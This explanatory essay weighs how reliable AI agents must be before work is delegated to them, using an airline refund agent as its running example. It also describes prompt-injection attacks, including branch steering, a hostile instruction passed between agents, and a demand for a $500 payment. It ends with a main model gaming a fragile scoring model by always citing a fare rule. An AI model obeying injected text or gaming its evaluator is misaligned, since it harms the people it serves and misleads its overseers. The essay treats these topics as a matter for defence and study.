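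Models from different companies share fewer errors than models from the same company, but they still share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the agreement among accurate models, since models that all give the right answer are marked wrong together when the key is wrong.

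These shared errors also make one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest, less accurate models scored too high, because errors they shared with that model were marked correct. The scores tended to be most inflated for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key. An airline using a second model to review its refunds should therefore at least buy it from a different supplier.

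Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If their errors had been independent, 15 models that were each right 80% of the time would have reached 99.6% by majority vote. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting can't identify which one.

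### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked far better on a task made of very small steps. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Language models that attempted the whole puzzle in one go almost always failed when it had more than five or six disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting with a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, to complete the 20-disk version without a mistake.

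Each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. The software kept sampling replies until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, then passed the winning position to the next call. It discarded any reply that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens.

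The error rate of this vote is easy to work out if there are only two candidate answers, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p. Suppose the right answer wins after j votes against it, so it has j + k votes in favour. That sequence of votes has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins instead, and the swapped sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely as the original, whatever j is. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has a twin of this kind, so the wrong answer is

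((1 − p)/p)^k

times as likely to win as the right one. When this number is small, it is almost exactly the chance of an error at each step. For a model that is right 99% of the time, it is (1/99)^k.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of error per step | Expected errors in 1,048,575 steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10,500 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 107 | practically zero |
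| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

A lead of three is therefore too small for a million steps at this error rate, but a lead of four is enough. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three because GPT-4.1-mini made fewer mistakes, on the order of one in a thousand when its replies were short. Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead of only one more. Voting fails when the task is split into large pieces. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time completes 1,000 moves without error about once in 23,000 attempts, so two copies would almost never produce the same correct run.

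Voting can help only one of the two refund agents that each got 60 of 100 requests right. It does nothing for the agent that always fails on the same 40. The other agent is useless on its own, but it has a 60% chance of success on every request. By the same formula, requiring a lead of 14 would raise its success rate to 99.7%, though this would take about 70 attempts per request. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If a model misreads a fare rule in the same way 60% of the time, a vote that requires a lead of three will be wrong 77% of the time.

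Shared errors appeared even in this puzzle. In a trial that tested 10,000 random moves twice, no move went wrong both times, which suggested that errors were independent. In the full run, however, far more moves started with two wrong votes than independent errors would produce, at least before the software discarded suspect replies. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly a tenth of the time, and discarding them did more to reduce these clusters of errors than to lower the average error rate.

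Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied a strategy that works, so the model only had to follow it. The position of the disks contains all the information needed for the next call. Each move has one right answer, and software can check whether replies match exactly. The researchers also knew all the answers in advance, so they could measure p before paying for the full run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could have solved the puzzle without a language model, and they leave open whether important tasks can be divided so finely. Some steps of a refund probably can, such as copying a booking reference or finding the fare class. But deciding whether a passenger's reason counts as hardship is a single step, and splitting it up doesn't make the right answer more likely.

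### Limiting the damage

A company can also accept that the model will sometimes fail and limit the damage a failure can do. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. A refund agent needs to read bookings and repay passengers, but not to delete records or choose the account that receives the money. If the payment software sends refunds only to the original card and never more than the original fare, even an attacker who fully controls the agent can recover at most the price of his own ticket.

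The same principle applies to information. An agent can't be tricked into revealing other passengers' records if it has never seen them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that limit the private data available in a conversation or keep each application's data separate.

Reversible actions help with the mistakes that remain. The airline could hold each payment for a day while separate software compares it with the flight records, so that errors can be caught before the airline sends the money. However, this would also make every honest passenger wait.

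In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose the stricter rule that untrusted text must have no way to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs for agents that can do less.

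| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu and never sees the results | Cause a wrong choice from the menu, if he writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get his own document misjudged |
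| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads outside text | Change the values that the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | Change the values in the program |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen from the message |

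None of these designs makes the model harder to fool. They reduce what an attacker gains by fooling it.

### Separating instructions from data

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A planning model receives only trusted instructions and writes a program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text, and the planning model never sees what it extracts. Ordinary software runs the program, tags each piece of data with its source and permitted readers (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), and checks the tags against written policies before using a tool.

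The refund desk would treat the airline's instruction to process a claim as trusted and the passenger's email as untrusted. The program might take the booking reference from the email, look up the booking, check the airline's own records for a cancellation and refund the original card. A sentence in the email demanding that $500 be sent to another account would have no effect, because the program has no step that pays another account.

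An injected instruction can still make the reading model's answer wrong, and the program will use that answer, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out. This does little harm if the program relies on the airline's records. But if the reading model judges whether the passenger's reason counts as hardship, a fraudster who controls its answer controls the payment. Tags can also miss information that leaks through the program's choices. If the program sends one message to passengers with a medical note and another to everyone else, the message reveals who has a note.

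*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of manipulation "branch steering" because the attacker makes the program take a branch it already contains. In one of the paper's attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website while still following its plan.

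The separation can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applications. An instruction hidden in the applicants' database passed through two agents as harmless data. A coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately between agents.

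On their benchmark, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of planted attacks across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the fix reduced it to zero. The zero is weak evidence by itself because the attacks were fixed in advance and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them unaided. The better reason to trust the design is that it prevents outside text from triggering a new action, however an attacker words it.

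### What the separation costs

CaMeL also prevents agents from completing some ordinary tasks. On 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten defences. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of five models it also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most.

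The drawbacks are greater when the agent has to look at a screen before deciding what to do. Such an agent normally checks the display after each click, but under CaMeL the planning model has to anticipate everything the display might show. Foerster and colleagues' programs for this kind of work averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for simpler office tasks, and kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

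An agent can't plan some requests, such as "do everything on the to-do list on this web page", without first reading untrusted text. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, found that every defence tested on GPT-4o sharply reduced its success rate. Ma and colleagues' results show that simpler tasks can hide this loss. Progent, which limits an agent to the tools a request seems to need, lowered the success rate by at most seven points on the older benchmark AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn's tasks it cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 46.7% to 6.7%. With ROPE, a defence that some of the same researchers developed, the rate was 43.3%, so the loss isn't inevitable, but other groups have yet to confirm that result.

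Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to such comparisons in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. In practice, they argue, a company would have a person approve every consequential action an unprotected agent takes. A protected agent needs approval only for actions that its policies don't already allow. Their agent, which has access to those policies when it plans, reduced the number of approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9. This is a fair defence of CaMeL for an airline that still employs clerks who can give approvals, but an airline that has removed them gets only the tasks the agent can finish without approval.

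### Handing over doubtful cases

An agent can pass the requests it is unsure of to a clerk, rather than having every request checked. Researchers call this deferral. Even for a well-calibrated agent, the value of deferral depends on discrimination, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures.

The table is for an agent that succeeds on 95% of requests. It shows how many failures the airline catches by sending clerks the tenth of requests on which the agent is least confident, and how many requests it must send them to raise the success rate on the rest to 99.5%. The calculations assume that the agent's confidence follows one bell curve for successes and another of the same width for failures.

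| Discrimination | Failures among the least confident 10% | Requests to hand over for 99.5% success on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 10% | cannot be reached |
| 0.72 | 30% | 98% |
| 0.90 | 64% | 44% |
| 0.95 | 79% | 22% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 100% | 5% |

GPT-5.5 had a discrimination of 0.72 on the airline tasks in Princeton's study. At that level, deferral removes some errors with little effort but is far from enough to justify unsupervised work on the tasks that aren't deferred. The exact percentages depend on the bell curves, and an airline should measure its own.

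Disagreement between copies can be another warning sign. If three copies each err independently on 1% of requests, a clerk who handled every disagreement would receive about 3% of requests. The copies would almost never agree on a wrong answer by chance, so nearly all the remaining errors would be ones they share. Either warning has to come before the agent pays.

### How well do people catch the remaining errors?

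Approvals and deferral both depend on a person, whose attention is limited. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and *APPA* (2026) argues that compulsory approvals make people approve too readily. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measured how many errors reviewers miss. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals an agent would need and assumed that people would grant them correctly.

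Noticing errors will probably get harder as agents improve, because errors become rarer. If the agent is right 99% of the time, a clerk who checks 300 drafts a day gets about three with errors. At 99.99%, the clerk gets one about every 33 working days, after nearly 10,000 correct drafts. An airline can measure whether clerks still notice errors by planting false drafts among the real ones and counting how many they reject. The planted drafts may also keep clerks alert, because they make errors less rare.

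Asking for fewer approvals might help, but each approval then covers more. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten tasks. Their agent can ask the user to vouch for the whole email once instead of approving ten actions, but if the user overlooks one malicious line, the agent can act on it without asking again. Some systems instead predict which actions the user would approve, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). If such a system learns from a careless user's approvals, it could well approve actions that the user should have rejected.

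### Which method suits which task?

| Method | Tasks it suits | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Small steps with one right answer, which the model gives more often than any wrong one | Errors that the copies share |
| Least privilege and reversible actions | Jobs that need little access and whose effects someone can undo | Frequent mistakes within the limits |
| Separating instructions from data | Jobs whose steps are known before anyone reads the outside text | False information in that text |
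| Deferral | Jobs in which confidence separates successes from failures | Confident mistakes |
| Human review | Results that a person can quickly compare with independent records | Mistakes that look normal |

The methods work better together, because one may catch a mistake that another misses. To handle a simple cancellation, an airline could fix the steps in advance, have several copies of the model vote on the booking details, allow refunds only to the original card and send disagreements to a clerk. These methods help much less with a complaint that calls for judgement.

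A plausible misreading of the airline's rules can get past all five checks. Suppose the fare conditions are ambiguous and every copy reads them too generously. The copies agree, the payment goes to the right passenger and stays under the limit, the agent reports high confidence, and a clerk who reads the rule the same way approves it. No individual payment looks wrong, but if this affects 2% of 500,000 requests a year and each refund is $50 too high, the airline loses $500,000 a year.

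## How could anyone show that a system is reliable enough?

An airline that wants to remove the clerk from its refund desk needs to know that the agent fails less often than the delegation rule allows. If an unnoticed failure costs $1,000, the limit is one failure in 200 requests. The simplest evidence is a long run of requests in which a clerk checked the agent's work and found nothing wrong.

### The rule of three

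Suppose the agent fails on each request with probability f, whatever happened on the others. The chance that it handles n requests without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of f that would make a clean run of this length less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound, which solves

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is very nearly −f, so

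f ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after 300 requests without a failure, the airline can be 95% confident that the agent fails on no more than about 1% of requests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean requests needed | Time at 500,000 requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 600 | half a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | three weeks |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 | 14 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 6,000 years |

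The airline can collect this evidence while clerks still check everything, so testing for a failure rate of one in 200 costs almost nothing extra. If a failure costs $1 million, the limit is one in 200,000, and the airline would have to keep paying clerks for more than a year before it could save anything.

An agent has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 20,000 requests, half the target rate of one in 10,000, would get through 30,000 requests without a failure only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would have to fail only about once in 585,000 requests. The airline could plan a test that allows some failures, but it would need about 47,000 requests to allow one and about 63,000 to allow two.

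The calculation is also valid only if someone notices every failure. If the clerk catches half of them, the airline needs twice as many requests with no detected failure.

### What a clean run assumes

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent. If 30,000 test requests consist of 300 groups of 100 near-copies, and the agent treats all the copies in a group alike, the airline has in effect run only 300 trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1%, not 0.01%.

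The test requests must also resemble those the agent will get in use, including the rare ones. If one request in a thousand involves a ticket split between two airlines, a run of 30,000 requests contains about 30 such tickets. Even if the agent handles all 30 correctly, it could still fail on almost 10% of tickets of this kind.

Finally, evidence from trials holds only if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, with no limit to how much worse it might be. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Strictly, then, the count of failure-free trials restarts from zero after every change.

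### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Engineers found these limits long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, such a computer would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years to produce one failure, which would be too few for a good estimate.

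Reaching a high reliability target by finding and fixing bugs can also take an impractical amount of testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, removing six bugs took a program from failing on nearly every input to failing on fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

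Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, and each later fault takes longer to appear and makes less difference once fixed. This somewhat supports the suspicion that each nine of reliability takes more work than the last.

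Voting among separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem either. Like language models, such programs share some errors, and both papers point out that measuring how often they fail together would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini also express the limit as a prediction. If someone starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

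t/(t + s).

The system therefore has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. The same reasoning applies to requests instead of hours. If the airline's system has processed 30,000 refunds without an error, it has an even chance of processing the next 30,000 without one, but only a 6% chance of going a year without one.

A very strong reason to trust the system beforehand can justify more optimism, but a developer's record rarely provides one. If a method has produced ten reliable systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh a 92% chance of being reliable, which is far too low for an aircraft. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that even the IEC 61508 industrial safety standard, which recommends statistical testing, acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

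Butler and Finelli found an exception that matters for agents. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, but a system that handles one a day has far fewer chances to fail in ten hours. Testers could demonstrate the same reliability for the slower system with some 400 million quick tests, which would take about 16 months at a tenth of a second each. Companies can likewise run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so the number of tests matters more than the time they take. But someone has to decide whether each result is right, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than running the software.

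### From test drives to passengers

Driverless cars are the best example of an autonomous system with a long public record. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

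This is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate this low to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough for a first comparison of injury rates. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before they sell rides. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until large numbers of the cars are on the road.

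Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has since driven nearly far enough for the 275-million-mile test. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
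| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo made this comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it. Its crash data comes from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and Waymo offers the data for download. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven. They cover passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the first 56.7 million miles.

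Crash counts from these two sources aren't quite comparable, because Waymo must report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't call the police. To correct for this, Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it may be understating its advantage in those categories.

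Other choices could favour Waymo. "Human drivers" includes drunk and distracted ones, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo's engineers also compare the car with an alert, sober driver when they assess how it avoids collisions, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who stepped out between vehicles near a school in Santa Monica. The car was travelling at 17 miles per hour and braked, and the child's injuries were minor, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A comparison with the average driver doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly outside a school.

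Waymo's percentages imply about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, but chance can't explain a difference this large. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on these streets, but the evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance, and that distance is just short of the 275 million miles that their test requires even if there are no deaths.

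### Failures that the averages missed

In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Combined with an existing feature that kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses, the new predictions could cause a car that had stopped for a school bus to treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

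Crash statistics were unlikely to reveal that Waymo's cars were passing school buses illegally, because a car that does this seldom hits anyone. The miles Waymo drove before August couldn't have revealed it either, because the fault appeared only with the new software release. Waymo found the cause about a month after that release reached most of its cars.

The correction didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which illustrates how low the human standard can be.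 The car was right to stop and request help, but the worker who was supposed to catch its mistakes gave the wrong answer.

Waymo responded to earlier criticism by saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and do so better than people, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Even if this is true, it doesn't show that the correction worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had in November 2026, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo says it has made further improvements and has had no citations since March, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports.

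The comparison covers city streets, so its low injury rate isn't evidence about freeways, where other failures occurred. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States. Waymo also filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision that occurred after a car briefly lost sight of the officer directing it. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, in The Straits Times, reports that Waymo had already installed the change for hand signals but was still working on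 the one for closed lanes.

Many failures can also happen at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic. Waymo suspended its service. In a blog post a few days later, it explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. It said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but a surge in requests caused delays. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively, and improve its emergency procedures.

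A test of one self-driving car at one dead traffic light would have gone well, because the difficulty came from many cars needing help from the same few people at once. An airline's AI refund agent could fail the same way. It might send 3% of requests to human clerks on a normal day. If a storm cancels 200 flights and raises both the number of requests and the share the agent passes on, the clerks will fall behind just when passengers most need an answer.

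### Why general agents are harder to certify

Waymo's cars operate only in certain places and conditions, so a regulator can respond to a failure by barring them from a kind of road. A general agent has no such boundary. Green's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?* describes researchers who tried to prove that a text-based system would always admit to being a machine when someone asked. The proof couldn't cover the unlimited ways people can phrase the question. An airline can set its own boundary by letting the agent handle only refunds, and it can narrow this further by accepting claims through a form instead of free text.

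Agents also change often. Suppose the supplier replaces the model every three months. The airline handles 125,000 requests in that time, so even a perfect record can't show a failure rate below about one in 42,000, and the airline gets this result just as the supplier is about to replace the model. Changes to the fare rules or the booking software further shorten the time in which the airline can test an unchanged system. Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends retesting agents regularly, since they can get worse without anyone noticing.

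Attackers break the assumption that test cases resemble real ones. Luca Arnaboldi, a security researcher whom Green interviewed, says he can't calculate the probability that someone will decide to put a rock on the road. Similarly, an airline can estimate how often a given attack works, but not how often people will try it or what they will try next.

Faulty answer keys, like those in τ-bench, also limit what testing can show. Someone has to decide whether a refund was right, whereas anyone can see whether an airbag inflated. If 1% of the answers in a test are wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail about 300 times in 30,000 trials, so the airline would have to examine every apparent failure to confirm a failure rate of one in 10,000. Even that review would miss cases where the agent made the same mistake as the answer key, because they would be marked correct.

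Agents are easier to test than cars. An airline can replay last year's claims overnight without hurting anyone, and run the same test on several suppliers' models. It can realistically gather enough evidence to check each version of the agent against a target of one failure in 200, or even one in 10,000, but not against a target as strict as aviation's.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it for as long as the system is in use. The Act's high-risk category includes software for choosing job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Developers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. They must also make the system resistant to errors and faults, for example with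 backups, and to attacks such as adversarial inputs and tampering with training data.

The article specifies no acceptable failure rate. It leaves the developer to justify what is appropriate for the system's purpose, and requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

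A vague standard can have legal force, but meeting it may take less than an engineer would want. The researchers in Green's article were checking compliance with a German media law, and the lawyers they worked with thought that their incomplete proof could count as a best effort, and therefore as compliance. That may be a sensible reading when a complete proof is impossible, but a customer still wouldn't know how often the system fails.

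In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing agents and began an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The initiative's announced aims were technical standards, common protocols and research on agents' security and identity. These would help an airline control what an agent can access and trace what it did, but they wouldn't set a maximum failure rate.

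None of these documents sets a required level of reliability for agents, as the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance does for aircraft. The Princeton group wants organisations to set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they deploy an agent, but it doesn't propose specific scores. A single number for all agents would make little sense, since the right one could be 17% success for sorting mail and 99.9995% for work in which a mistake costs $1 million. A regulator could instead require each company to name its own number and publish the evidence for it.

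### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Safety cases are common in industries like nuclear power and railways. Waymo uses one to justify operating without human drivers, and says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish what counts as "safe enough". UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is also built around a safety case and doesn't set a pass mark. The UK AI Security Institute has worked on safety cases for advanced AI, focusing mainly on severe dangers.

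A safety case divides one overall claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the refund agent, the overall claim might be that it can pay up to $500 per request without review.

| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It fails on fewer than one ordinary request in 200 | At least 600 recent requests without a failure, checked against the booking records |
| It can't pay anyone except the original cardholder | The code of the payment software, and tests of that code |
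| Fraud will cost less than clerks would | Attempts by skilled attackers on the complete system, and an alarm that stops payments if losses rise |
| The evidence still applies | A rule that brings the clerks back whenever the model, tools or fare rules change |

The second claim has to hold almost without exception, and no feasible number of trials could show that a language model will never pay the wrong person. But the model doesn't need to be this reliable, because the airline can put the restriction in a short piece of ordinary software that engineers can read and test thoroughly. That leaves only the first claim for the statistical tests, and it is modest enough for them to support.

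One weak claim weakens a whole safety case, and whoever writes the case usually wants the system approved. An independent reviewer can look for claims the writer left out, such as one about how the system behaves when every passenger writes in on the same day. Littlewood and Strigini warn that people tend to combine different kinds of evidence informally and unconvincingly. Even when Littlewood and Strigini rigorously combined a good development record with a long test without failures, the two together supported only slightly more confidence than either did alone.

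Waymo says it assesses each software release before approving it, so the version that drove past school buses presumably passed. The fault became known because Waymo was monitoring its cars on the road and police were issuing citations. A refund agent has no equivalent of the police to catch its errors, and passengers who receive too much money rarely complain. The airline's safety case would therefore need to include regular checks of a random sample of payments and specify in advance how many errors would lead the airline to return the work to clerks.

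## Should robustness, rather than capability, decide what is delegated?

The argument for letting robustness decide what people delegate, however well a system scores on capability, has four steps.

1. Delegation removes the person who would have caught the system's errors before they took effect.
2. The harm then depends on how the system fails, and a few rare or extreme failures can account for most of it.
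3. Capability scores give average success under test conditions, so they reveal little about those failures.
4. People therefore shouldn't leave a capable but fragile system to work alone.

The first step follows from the definition of delegation, although an auditor may still catch some errors later. The second depends on the job. It holds for a refund agent that destroys $1 million of records once in 10,000 requests, but not for an agent that sorts requests into folders, where most mistakes do about the same harm. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the third step with two imaginary file-management agents that each succeed 80% of the time. One sometimes misnames a folder, while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

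The conclusion therefore holds only for work in which an uncaught failure is serious. The argument also supports requiring reliability as a whole, of which robustness is only one part. An agent that pays a claim on one run and refuses it on the next, when nothing has changed, is inconsistent rather than fragile, but it is just as unfit to work alone.

### A necessary condition or the main obstacle?

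Robustness could be necessary for unsupervised work even if agents mainly lack something else. Rabanser and colleagues defend a version of this weaker claim, that agents should be more reliable the more autonomy they have. They call reliability a "hard prerequisite" when the agent's output is the final action. They also warn that companies that treat good reliability scores as sufficient could deploy agents too early.

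The reliability a job needs rises with the losses from errors that nobody will catch, so autonomy is only a rough guide to it. An agent that sorts requests into folders can be wrong most of the time and still be worth leaving unsupervised. An assistant whose work is reviewed may still need to be right almost always if the reviewer approves everything.

The Princeton group's own results for ordinary customer service don't support the stronger claim that fragility is the main obstacle, and that companies could delegate far more if researchers fixed it. Making Gemini 3.1 Pro perfectly robust to rewording would recover about 13 percentage points of accuracy on the airline tasks, but the model would still fail on 18% of them, far above the 0.5% failure rate at which the airline could remove its clerk. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy to rewording on these tasks and still failed on a fifth of them.

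Rabanser and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. But that category included hallucinations, inaccuracy and the trouble of checking answers, so it covers lack of capability as well as lack of robustness.

The claim that robustness, rather than capability, should decide what is delegated is more plausible where strangers can write to the agent and profit from its mistakes. An agent that handles 99.9% of honest claims correctly is still unfit to pay refunds on its own if a fraudster has a message that works half the time and can send it without limit. For an agent that only reads a company's own records, ordinary mistakes are likely to matter more than attacks.

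### When one model judges another

FAR.AI's argument is about delegation during training. People can't rate millions of outputs, so developers often, in effect, delegate the judging to a second model, a helper trained to predict how people would rate them. They then train the main model to get high scores from the helper.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that many methods of giving AI systems the right aims will fail if the helper model that scores the main model's outputs is fragile. Training changes the main model in whatever way raises its score. If the helper overrates some kind of output, the main model learns to produce it, and a more capable main model can find more of the helper's mistakes. For example, if the helper gives high marks to any refund decision that cites a fare rule, the main model could learn to cite a rule every time, whether or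 not it applies.

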